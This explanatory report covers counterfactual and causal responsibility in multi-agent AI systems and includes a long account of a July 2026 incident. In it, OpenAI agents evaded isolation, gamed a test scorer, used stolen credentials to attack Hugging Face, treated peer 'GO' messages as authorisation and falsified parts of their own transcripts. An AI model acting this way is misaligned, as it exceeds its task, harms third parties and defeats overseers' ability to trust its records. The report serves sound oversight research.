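A counterfactual explanation describes how an outcome would have differed if something earlier had been different. *MACIE* (2025) sets out a procedure for calculating this in a group of agents. It replaces one agent's actions with actions drawn from a baseline, uses a learned causal model to predict how the other agents and the environment would respond, and records the outcome. It then repeats the process *K* times with different replacement actions. If *Y*ₖ is the outcome of repetition *k*, the average counterfactual outcome is

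*Ȳ* = (1/*K*) Σₖ *Y*ₖ

An investigator who changes one agent's message should let the other agents respond to the change. If A's message were changed to "1,000 parts" but B's order were kept as it was, 10,000 parts would still arrive and A's wording would appear to make no difference.

Suppose the investigator can rerun the real agents and does so 100 times with the message "1,000 parts". In 98 runs A receives 1,000 parts and in two it receives 10,000, for an average of 1,180. The investigator should also rerun the original message, because language models do not always respond to the same text in the same way. Suppose that "10 lots" leads to 10,000 parts in 70 of 100 runs and to 1,000 in the other 30, for an average of 7,300. It would be more useful to tell A's staff that the wording raised the chance of a tenfold order from 2% to 70% than to give them these averages, since A never received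 1,180 or 7,300 parts in any run.

Turning simulations into something a person can use is therefore a separate task. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), Balint Gyevnar and colleagues address causal explanations of agents that make a series of decisions among other agents. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) uses language models, which can put simulated alternatives into words.

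Several counterfactuals may be true at once. The mistake would also have been avoided if B's or C's agent had asked a question. Which counterfactual to mention depends on who is asking, because A's staff can change how their agent words its orders, while C's staff can add a check on large orders. Choosing a helpful explanation is separate from deciding which agent was at fault.

These explanations are only as good as the simulation. A can rerun its own agent, but it would have to guess how B's agent would respond, and B's supplier may have replaced the model since the order. Firms that want counterfactual explanations involving other firms' agents would all need to keep old versions of their agents available for testing, or at least agree to answer one another's "what if" questions.

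### How agents' communication becomes harder to read

Agents that work together for a while develop conventions. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes two cases from that year. In one, a moderator was deleting a wiki's pages in alphabetical order, and agents made backup pages with names beginning with "ZZZ" so that the backups would survive longer. In the other, the July incident, agents began their messages with "zz" to put them at the top of a tool's list, which was in reverse alphabetical order. An auditor who had learned what the prefix was for in one case would have misread it in the other.

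The agents in July also developed message types, mailboxes, and words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP for managing shared resources. These spread by imitation, though some agents reinvented them independently. A reader can't tell from the word "VETO" alone who was entitled to use it or whether the others obeyed. So far, the evidence shows agents developing conventions like these, which people can work out with some effort, but not inventing whole private languages. But Reid and colleagues note that such patterns can become entrenched once enough agents follow them, and each new convention adds to what an outsider has to learn.

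Researchers have also let agents exchange internal states instead of text. As a language model reads, it stores numbers in a key-value cache so it can refer back to earlier text without processing it again. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that another model can use. The second model receives the first one's processing of a question without a written message, and the two models can come from different developers.

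*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents LatentMAS, a system that needs no extra training. Ordinarily, a model turns its internal state into a token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, then takes that token as input for the next step. In LatentMAS, an agent feeds its internal state directly into its next step and passes its cache to the next agent when it finishes.

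| | Cache-to-Cache | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 3.1–5.4% higher than with text messages | Up to 14.6% higher than single models and teams that use text |
| Speed | 2.5 times as fast on average | 4 to 4.3 times as fast |
| Text left to read | None from the sending model, which wrote 80 tokens per question in a timing test with text messages | Only the last agent's answer |

These results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the gains vary by task. On one set of easy science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model in LatentMAS scored 98.8% using 490 tokens, while a team that used text scored 99.1% using 2,085. A developer could accept the lower score to save money, and an investigator would then lose most of the written record.

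An operator could save the caches, but they would be long arrays of numbers. Probes might detect some properties in them, but would have the weaknesses described above. For now, only operators with access to the models' internals can use the practice. Two firms that rent models from different developers would still have to use text.

Exchanging internal states might also prevent some misunderstandings. Fu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that tells a writing agent where to insert some content. The written instruction is ambiguous, and the writer puts the content in the wrong place. The cache also conveys how the coder understood the location. Sharing it might likewise have conveyed what "10 lots" meant and prevented the error, even though this method leaves investigators without a readable order.

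### Efficiency against legibility

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt et al., 2025) lists explanations of agents' collective behaviour among the requirements for trustworthy multi-agent systems. This requirement conflicts with efficiency. According to Reid and colleagues, agents may plan and coordinate better in compressed formats that humans cannot read, yet many available safeguards depend on humans reading what agents write. A developer who adopts such formats for efficiency could therefore disable those safeguards before anyone has found replacements.

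Restricting the form of messages can ease the conflict. If every order must have a quantity, a unit and a delivery date in separate fields, agents have less room for shorthand, and software can check that nothing is missing. This suits routine transactions better than open-ended work, for which Fu and colleagues consider rigid templates too inflexible. Two firms can still read the same fields differently, as the parts case showed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for conventions across industries on how agents explain their actions to one another and to users. These conventions could include common definitions.

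Another approach is to let agents communicate in any form and translate their messages for people. Reid and colleagues leave open whether anyone can develop tools to interpret illegible traces. A full translation of internal states may be too long to be practical. Zou and colleagues estimate, on an assumption about how models represent concepts, that one step of internal reasoning in a 14-billion-parameter model can carry as much information as about 471 tokens of text. They allow each agent 80 steps, which would come to nearly 38,000 tokens. A usable translation would have to be a summary, and its readers would need a way to check it. They could, for example, give the summary to a new agent and see whether it acts as the original recipient did. A match would show that the summary contained enough information to produce that action, though the original agent might have acted for other reasons.

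In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building systems out of small agents with deliberately limited abilities. People should be able to tell what each agent can observe, what it can do and what it is trying to achieve. Interfaces would specify the types of input and output, and the system would record where information came from. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system may be less generally capable for the same computing power, but they think being able to isolate failures and verify behaviour is worth it.

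The proposal makes individual agents easier to explain and shows what passes between them, which supplies some of what the composition argument lacks. It would not have been enough in the parts case, where four agents already had narrow jobs and exchanged short, readable messages. Hyland and colleagues also recognise that the small agents need coordinating. If that takes an orchestrator with broad abilities and access to everything, the orchestrator is itself a large opaque system. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several check one another, publishing their rules for assigning tasks, and referring safety-critical assignments to humans or certified systems.

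## A test case: 1,200 agents on a message board in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do either. The agents left unusually full records, including their written reasoning, so the incident is a good test of how far investigators can explain what agents do together.

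*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. OpenAI let the three work on its premises for six days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers a longer period and includes the company's own mistakes.

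### From a request for help to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

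On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a software cache that the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version did not include it, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

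The attack grew out of this search. Agents exploited a series of security flaws to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's systems, where many hoped to learn how the scorer worked. No single agent planned the whole operation. The agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face. Another found some on the public internet and posted them, and the next morning it discovered a way to read private data. A third agent reproduced this and posted the result. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

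### How the agents organised themselves

Agents used handles, often based on their tasks. The founder of the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget for working on it, and the founder passed on its notes. This successor became one of the main coordinators. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often gave parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received an assignment traceable to the successor.

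The successor therefore acted much like an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed it and other agents could ignore it. It had some agents recruit volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteers fail their own tasks. When one volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, another agent urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that it would go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it did.

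As the list of messages grew unwieldy, agents set up mailboxes. The first, on 9 July, never received a message. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and others adopted it. One did so seven minutes after a new mailbox appeared, and its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

Under the agents' rules for shared resources, an agent could use HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a proposal, and only a file's "owner" was allowed to change it. In one case, a file disappeared from the shared cache while its owner was not responding. A teammate tested a copy it had, considered whether breaking the ownership rule was worse than leaving the file missing, and looked at what another agent had done in a similar situation. It then announced a countdown, received no veto and posted the copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and said it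 would hold off making changes itself.

In another case, an agent announced a riskier action and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. Both agents treated silence as consent, but silence is weak evidence of agreement if the others have no time to read and respond. The two cases would look alike in a log that listed only the announcement, the absence of a veto and the action, so an auditor would also need to know how long the agent waited and whether anyone had read the announcement.

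Agents did not always follow the rules. One agent found that somebody had changed a shared file despite its HOLD, and OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking others' work and "ignored our pause requests".

Agents could also post under one another's names. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing important messages. An agent creates two linked keys, publishes one and signs with the other, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

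The scheme lacked a root of trust, which is a party that the agents already trusted to confirm whose key was whose. A valid signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that this agent had any right to give orders. Showing that would take credentials that trace the agent's authority back to a principal.

### Reconstructing what happened

The investigators had two main datasets. One held 1.2 million entries from the board. Many were pieces of files that agents had split up, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other dataset held about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could see why an agent had sent a message and what its readers did next.

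To check how complete the transcripts were, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the author of each. They found the exact step that produced 93 of them, and the likely author of six more. They concluded that they had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, but that these covered only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board, because many transcripts had gaps.

An earlier version of the investigation relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Most of the activity was missing from them, which the investigators discovered only by tracing messages. They could identify who wrote three of 15 messages about the attack, and a larger check by OpenAI put the share of messages that could be traced to their writers at roughly 30%. OpenAI later added a set of transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had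 used the board. The investigators learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such falsified entries. Those the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and when the agents reasoned about falsification, their target was the automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would have been harder to detect. A complete trace is less useful as evidence if the agents it describes can alter it.

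The order of events was also partly an estimate. The transcripts gave no times for individual steps, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. This uncertainty matters most for working out which of two agents had an idea first.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of model time that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators spot-checked the work but often had to trust it. They could not rule out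 that the agents had deceived them deliberately, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

Even the short messages were hard to interpret. The board's first message said HELP, named a task and a bug, and ended with "NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA". The agent meant that no other part of the program used the output of the bug, so its task was impossible. Outsiders would struggle to guess this, yet other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, a complete record of the messages would still lack some of the context that the agents relied on to communicate.

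OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their findings, but their report is not equivalent to one from a body that could demand evidence and publish all of it.

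### Approval from other agents

The agents had instructions to attack only one specific program, through one specific flaw. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

Other agents treated messages on the board as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but held off, writing that the user had not asked for this. Another agent, which also had no authority to approve the attack, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

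This confusion also affected the investigation. An agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The AI analyst that summarised the case did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the summary and judged that it might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. Anyone who uses AI to decide who was responsible for an incident needs to check whose approval the AI treats as valid.

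Agents could also use the board to restrain each other. During a large break-in, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using email credentials on a computer the agents had broken into. It asked the others to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it on ethical grounds, calling it social engineering, and the first agent complied.

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had AI analysts label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

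| Reason detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons other than another agent's instructions, and removing a single coordinator might not have stopped the attack. The successor that had handed out many assignments was not a main coordinator of the attack, and it seems to have lost interest when it found that Hugging Face's systems had no connection to its test.

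Some agents refused, though neither account gives a total. One called the activity malicious and wrote that it should stay out, and OpenAI quotes another that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." OpenAI takes the refusals as a sign that some ethical boundaries could survive in the group, whereas Wijk and colleagues stress that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Both can be true, but the second better describes a board where over 90% of the active agents joined in.

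A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. According to an AI analyst, some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote. Some reported problems to the board instead. OpenAI could give its agents a clear way to reach a person, but that alone might change little, because so few agents considered contacting one and none looked for a way.

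### The two companies' accounts

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew where the attack had come from. The disclosure attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and reported access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs and those on a computer the attackers had used. The quoted passage refers to "the agent" in the singular. Hundreds of agents that shared tools and login details could look like one attacker to the victim.

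OpenAI had the opposite problem. It could see its agents but did not know they were behind the breach. According to its longer technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later, after an alert about activity inside its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had to compare evidence to establish that they were investigating the same incident.

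OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to a similar board used by agents taking ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and restarted its tests. The leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. OpenAI had also not extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. It now estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it tested this already knowing what to look for.

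OpenAI and the outside investigators differ on some details. OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face credentials in the agents' main find, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. The investigators published their report without having seen OpenAI's, so they could not resolve the difference.

OpenAI and the investigators also differ on motive. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to their tasks, and the investigators on agents trying to understand the scorer. An AI analyst judged that about 60% of the 100 agents in the sample were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records, but the two motives were often hard to separate. The agents' messages, actions and reasoning provide good evidence that they coordinated and knew they were exceeding their task. Their main motive is a matter of interpretation, and so is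 the "altruism" some professed when they took risks for others.

### What the investigators were not asked

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This left out the earlier message boards and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which continued until 19 July. The investigators also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour.

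On those matters, outsiders depend mainly on what OpenAI has chosen to publish. Regulators may not be able to require the company to disclose more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work together on other tasks. It found that such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that training had also reinforced some kinds of cheating. The increase is consistent with OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it, since agents might also have learned to communicate because it helped them cheat. A stronger test would compare the model with a similar one trained without multi-agent tasks, but only OpenAI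 could currently run that test.

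## Causal responsibility: which agent made the difference

An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if its actions made a difference to that outcome, whether or not it is morally to blame. The investigators of the July incident could trace nearly every message they sampled to its author, but knowing who wrote the messages is not enough to determine which agents made a difference to the attack.

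### Where the but-for test fails

Lawyers often begin by asking whether an outcome would have happened but for a given action. This test works well for the misreading in the parts case. Without the misreading, C would have received an order for 1,000 parts.

The but-for test fails when more agents contribute than are needed to produce the outcome. Suppose five agents vote on whether to release a new version of a program, and three approvals are enough. All five approve, and the release deletes customers' files. If any one agent had voted against it, the release would still have gone out on a 4–1 vote. No agent passes the test, although the five votes were the only reason the release went out.

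The test also fails when one agent acts before another that would have done the same thing. Suppose, in a simplified version of the July attack, that one agent finds login details and posts them at noon. A second agent, searching in the same place, would have posted them at one o'clock but stops when it sees the first agent's post. The attack would have gone ahead without the first agent, so by this test that agent was not a cause, even though the attackers used the details it posted.

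### Actual causation

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles both cases. The investigator begins with a model, which is a list of the relevant factors with a rule for how each depends on the others. An action then counts as a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the action under some contingency, meaning some setting of the other factors, which may differ from the real one. With the contingency in place, the outcome disappears if the agent acts differently. It must remain if the agent acts as it did, even when the investigator resets any of the factors outside the contingency to what they really were.
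3. The description of the cause contains nothing superfluous. "Approved the release and renamed a file" is not a cause if the approval alone meets the other conditions.

In the 5–0 vote, a suitable contingency is that two of the other agents vote against. The release then passes 3–2 and would fail if any one of the remaining three also voted against. This holds whichever agent we test, so every agent's vote was a cause.

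For the login details, the contingency is that the second agent never searches. The attack then depends on the first agent's search, which makes that search a cause. The second agent's search does not meet the second condition, even though the attack would depend on it if the first agent had never searched. The second agent actually posted nothing, and when the investigator resets that fact in this contingency, nobody posts the details and the attack fails even though the second agent searched.

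Which agents count as causes depends on what the causal model includes. If it includes who searched but not who posted, both agents count as causes. An investigator therefore needs to know who acted first, and in the July incident the estimated times were sometimes wrong by hours.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under this definition, an agent's vote is as much a cause at 5–0 as at 3–2. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility to distinguish the two. If an action is a cause, its degree is

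1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the action. An action that is not a cause has degree 0. At 5–0, two other agents must change their votes before any one vote decides the matter, so each agent's degree is 1/3. At 3–2, every approving vote is already decisive, which gives the three approving agents a degree of 1 and the two others 0. In an election won by 1,001 votes to none, each voter's degree is only 1/501.

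According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the degree of responsibility broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But the degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 5/3 in a 5–0 vote and to 3 in a 3–2 vote.

The degree of responsibility also assumes that the investigator may change one vote without changing the others. But if the five agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, they may well all vote the same way. The investigator can account for this by adding the operator's choice of model to the list of factors. If five copies of a different model would all have rejected the release, the choice of model has degree 1, while each vote still has degree 1/3.

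### Shares that add up

The Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games, divides an outcome among its contributors. The investigator starts by imagining that every agent acted differently, then switches the agents one at a time, in random order, to what they really did. The agent whose switch brings about the outcome gets the credit for that order, and its share is its average credit over all possible orders. In general, agent *i* out of *n* receives

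*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*, and *v*(*S*) is 1 if the outcome happens when only the members of *S* act as they really did, and 0 otherwise.

When the vote is 5–0, the third approval always completes the majority. Each agent comes third in one-fifth of the orders, so each has a share of 1/5. The table gives both measures for an approving agent, with any votes against held fixed.

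| Vote | Other changes needed (*k*) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The two measures can also rank agents differently. Suppose a release goes ahead unless a security agent and at least one of two reviewers object, and nobody objects. Each of the three has a degree of 1/2, because one other agent would have had to object before its own objection counted. But the security agent could have stopped the release with either reviewer, while each reviewer needed the security agent in particular, so the Shapley share is 2/3 for the security agent and 1/6 for each reviewer. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses a three-player example with this structure to argue that the degree ignores how many groups an agent belongs to. It also notes that degrees can be compared across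 cases, while a Shapley-style value only compares participants within a single case.

The degree is therefore useful for judging how close an agent was to deciding the outcome alone, and the Shapley value for dividing the outcome among a fixed set of agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to turn a team's overall score into a training reward for each language model on the team, with negative rewards for models that make the team worse.

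### Three necessary failures in the parts case

Suppose A pays for 9,000 unwanted parts only if B's agent misreads the lot, C's agent accepts the order without asking about its size, and D's agent pays without comparing the invoice with A's original message. A check by either C's agent or D's agent would have stopped the purchase.

Each failure passes the but-for test, so *k* is 0 and all three have a degree of responsibility of 1. The harm appears only once all three are in place. Each failure comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

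The degrees are more useful to a firm that wants to prevent a repeat, because they show three places where a single change would have been enough, and the firm can choose the cheapest. The shares measure something different and vary oddly with the number of participants. If A's ambiguous wording counts as a fourth necessary factor, every degree stays at 1 but every share falls to 1/4. With nine missed checks in the chain, B's share would be 1/10, although its misreading would be just as necessary as before. This is one reason not to use the shares to apportion damages, which is a legal question.

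The investigator must also decide what to replace each agent's real action with. The calculation above replaces a failure with correct conduct. Removing B's agent instead would leave the agents of C and D with no order to accept or pay for, and the result would show only that the process needs every agent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related point that an agent's contribution depends on the structure of the workflow and on what the agent received from others.

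Neither measure singles out B, though most people probably would. This may be because people compare what happened with what is normal. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes normality into account, because normality is well known to affect which events people call causes. Reading a lot as 1,000 parts is abnormal if a lot is usually 100, whereas suppliers normally accept large, valid orders.

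### Blame and what an agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define "blame" as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before it acted. To calculate it, they multiply the probability of each situation the agent considered possible by the degree of responsibility the action would have in that situation, then add up the results.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought he was as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

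In the parts case, suppose B's agent saw a 10% chance that A's lot meant 100 parts, and a 50% chance that C and D would both miss a mistake. If these chances are independent, its blame is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.05. Now suppose A's catalogue, which B's agent should have read, defined a lot as 100 parts. If we judge the agent by what it should have known, its blame is 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. If it should also have known that C and D never check order sizes, its blame is 1.

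The choice between actual and proper knowledge therefore matters a great deal, and the formula leaves it open. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories consider what the agent believed beforehand, what it should have believed, or what it believes afterwards. For a language model, an investigator could at least establish what information the agent had in its context when it acted. The example also has the awkward implication that an agent gets a lower degree of blame if it expects others to catch its mistakes, even if all the others are relying on someone else in the same way.

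*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) sets a stricter condition, that an agent or group is to blame only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. On this view, an agent that could have stopped a runaway program by typing a password is not to blame if it had never seen the password.

### Groups and sequences of decisions

A definition of blame for single agents can miss what a group could have done. In a 5–0 vote, no agent could have stopped the release alone, but the five could easily have stopped it together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) first defines the group's blameworthiness, taking into account that its members might have coordinated, and then divides it among them. This approach suits the July attack, in which hundreds of agents took part and one agent's refusal might have changed nothing.

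Agents also act more than once. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou et al., 2022) extends actual causation to a standard model in which several agents make a series of decisions and none sees the whole situation. They argue that a measure of responsibility should consider how many actual causes an agent takes part in and whether the agent can manipulate its own degree of responsibility. For example, an agent might lower its degree by repeating a mistake. Suppose it puts the same wrong quantity in two messages, either of which would have led to the wrong order. Correcting one message would not have prevented the wrong order, so each message has a degree of only 1/2. If the agent had made the mistake once, the degree would have been 1.

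Responsibility is also hard to compute over long sequences. Chockler and Halpern prove that finding its exact degree belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast on every large case. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising combinations of changes instead of trying them all.

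All these calculations start from a model of what would have happened if the agents had chosen differently. For a real network, someone has to build that model from the trace or by running the agents again.

### Sorting failures by type

The best-known catalogue of what goes wrong in groups of agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises it, MAST sorts 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure under three headings. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains the headings:

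- System design issues include agents violating the specification of their task or role, and systems with no condition for stopping.
- Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, such as ignoring another agent's input.
- Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of intermediate and final results.

Two of the types listed in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) fit the parts case. B's agent failed to ask for clarification, and D's agent arguably verified incorrectly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar chain of agents producing a forecast. The later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance.

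MAST's failure types come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares them with failures among agents that have separate principals and private information. Some MAST types, such as losing the shared conversation history, do not arise among such agents. Others change meaning, because the same act can serve one principal faithfully and be a failure for another. For example, C's agent served C well by accepting a large order.

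Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their view that good design "requires organizational understanding". The parts case supports their conclusion, since a more capable agent might still lack A's definition of "lot". But Anthropic's game-building experiments suggest that better models can remove some of these failures, because the choice of model mattered more than how the prompt organised the team.

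After classifying the failures in a trace, someone still has to work out which one made the difference to the outcome. For example, a trace can contain both a failure to ask and a poor check.

### Who&When: finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of agents, all assembled automatically except Magentic-One, which was built by hand. The agents had to answer questions that required several steps, such as searching the web and reading files. For each failure, three experts identified the responsible agent and the step at which it made its decisive error.

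An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. The definition assumes that the actions after the correction are also adjusted to be right, which makes success more likely than if the other agents responded as they really would. The experts applied this definition by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have done. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels before they reached a consensus.

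Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. Giving GPT-4o the whole log at once was the most accurate method for agents, identifying the right agent in 53.5% of cases. Going through the log step by step was better for finding the step where the error occurred, but was right in only 14.2% of cases. Random guesses would average about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method had close to 0% accuracy for steps. The methods were more useful when results were combined across many logs, since all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One.

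### What later benchmarks changed

Attribution was difficult partly because Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably attribute 21% or more of the benchmark's failures from such logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, details of how each system works and software for rerunning it. With the full trace, a model that could search through the records found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system details, it found the right step in only 17%. In a chain of firms, each firm normally lacks these inputs and details for the other firms' agents.

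TraceElephant also assigns blame by a different rule. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error and misses it, the failure belongs to that agent, because until then the system could have recovered. Under the earliest-error rule of Who&When, the decisive error in the parts case is B's misreading, unless A's wording already counts as a mistake. Under TraceElephant's rule, the decisive error could be the payment by D's agent, but only if that agent's job included checking the order against what A wanted and not just against the invoice. An attribution method that gives the same answer on both benchmarks could therefore be right on one and wrong on the other.

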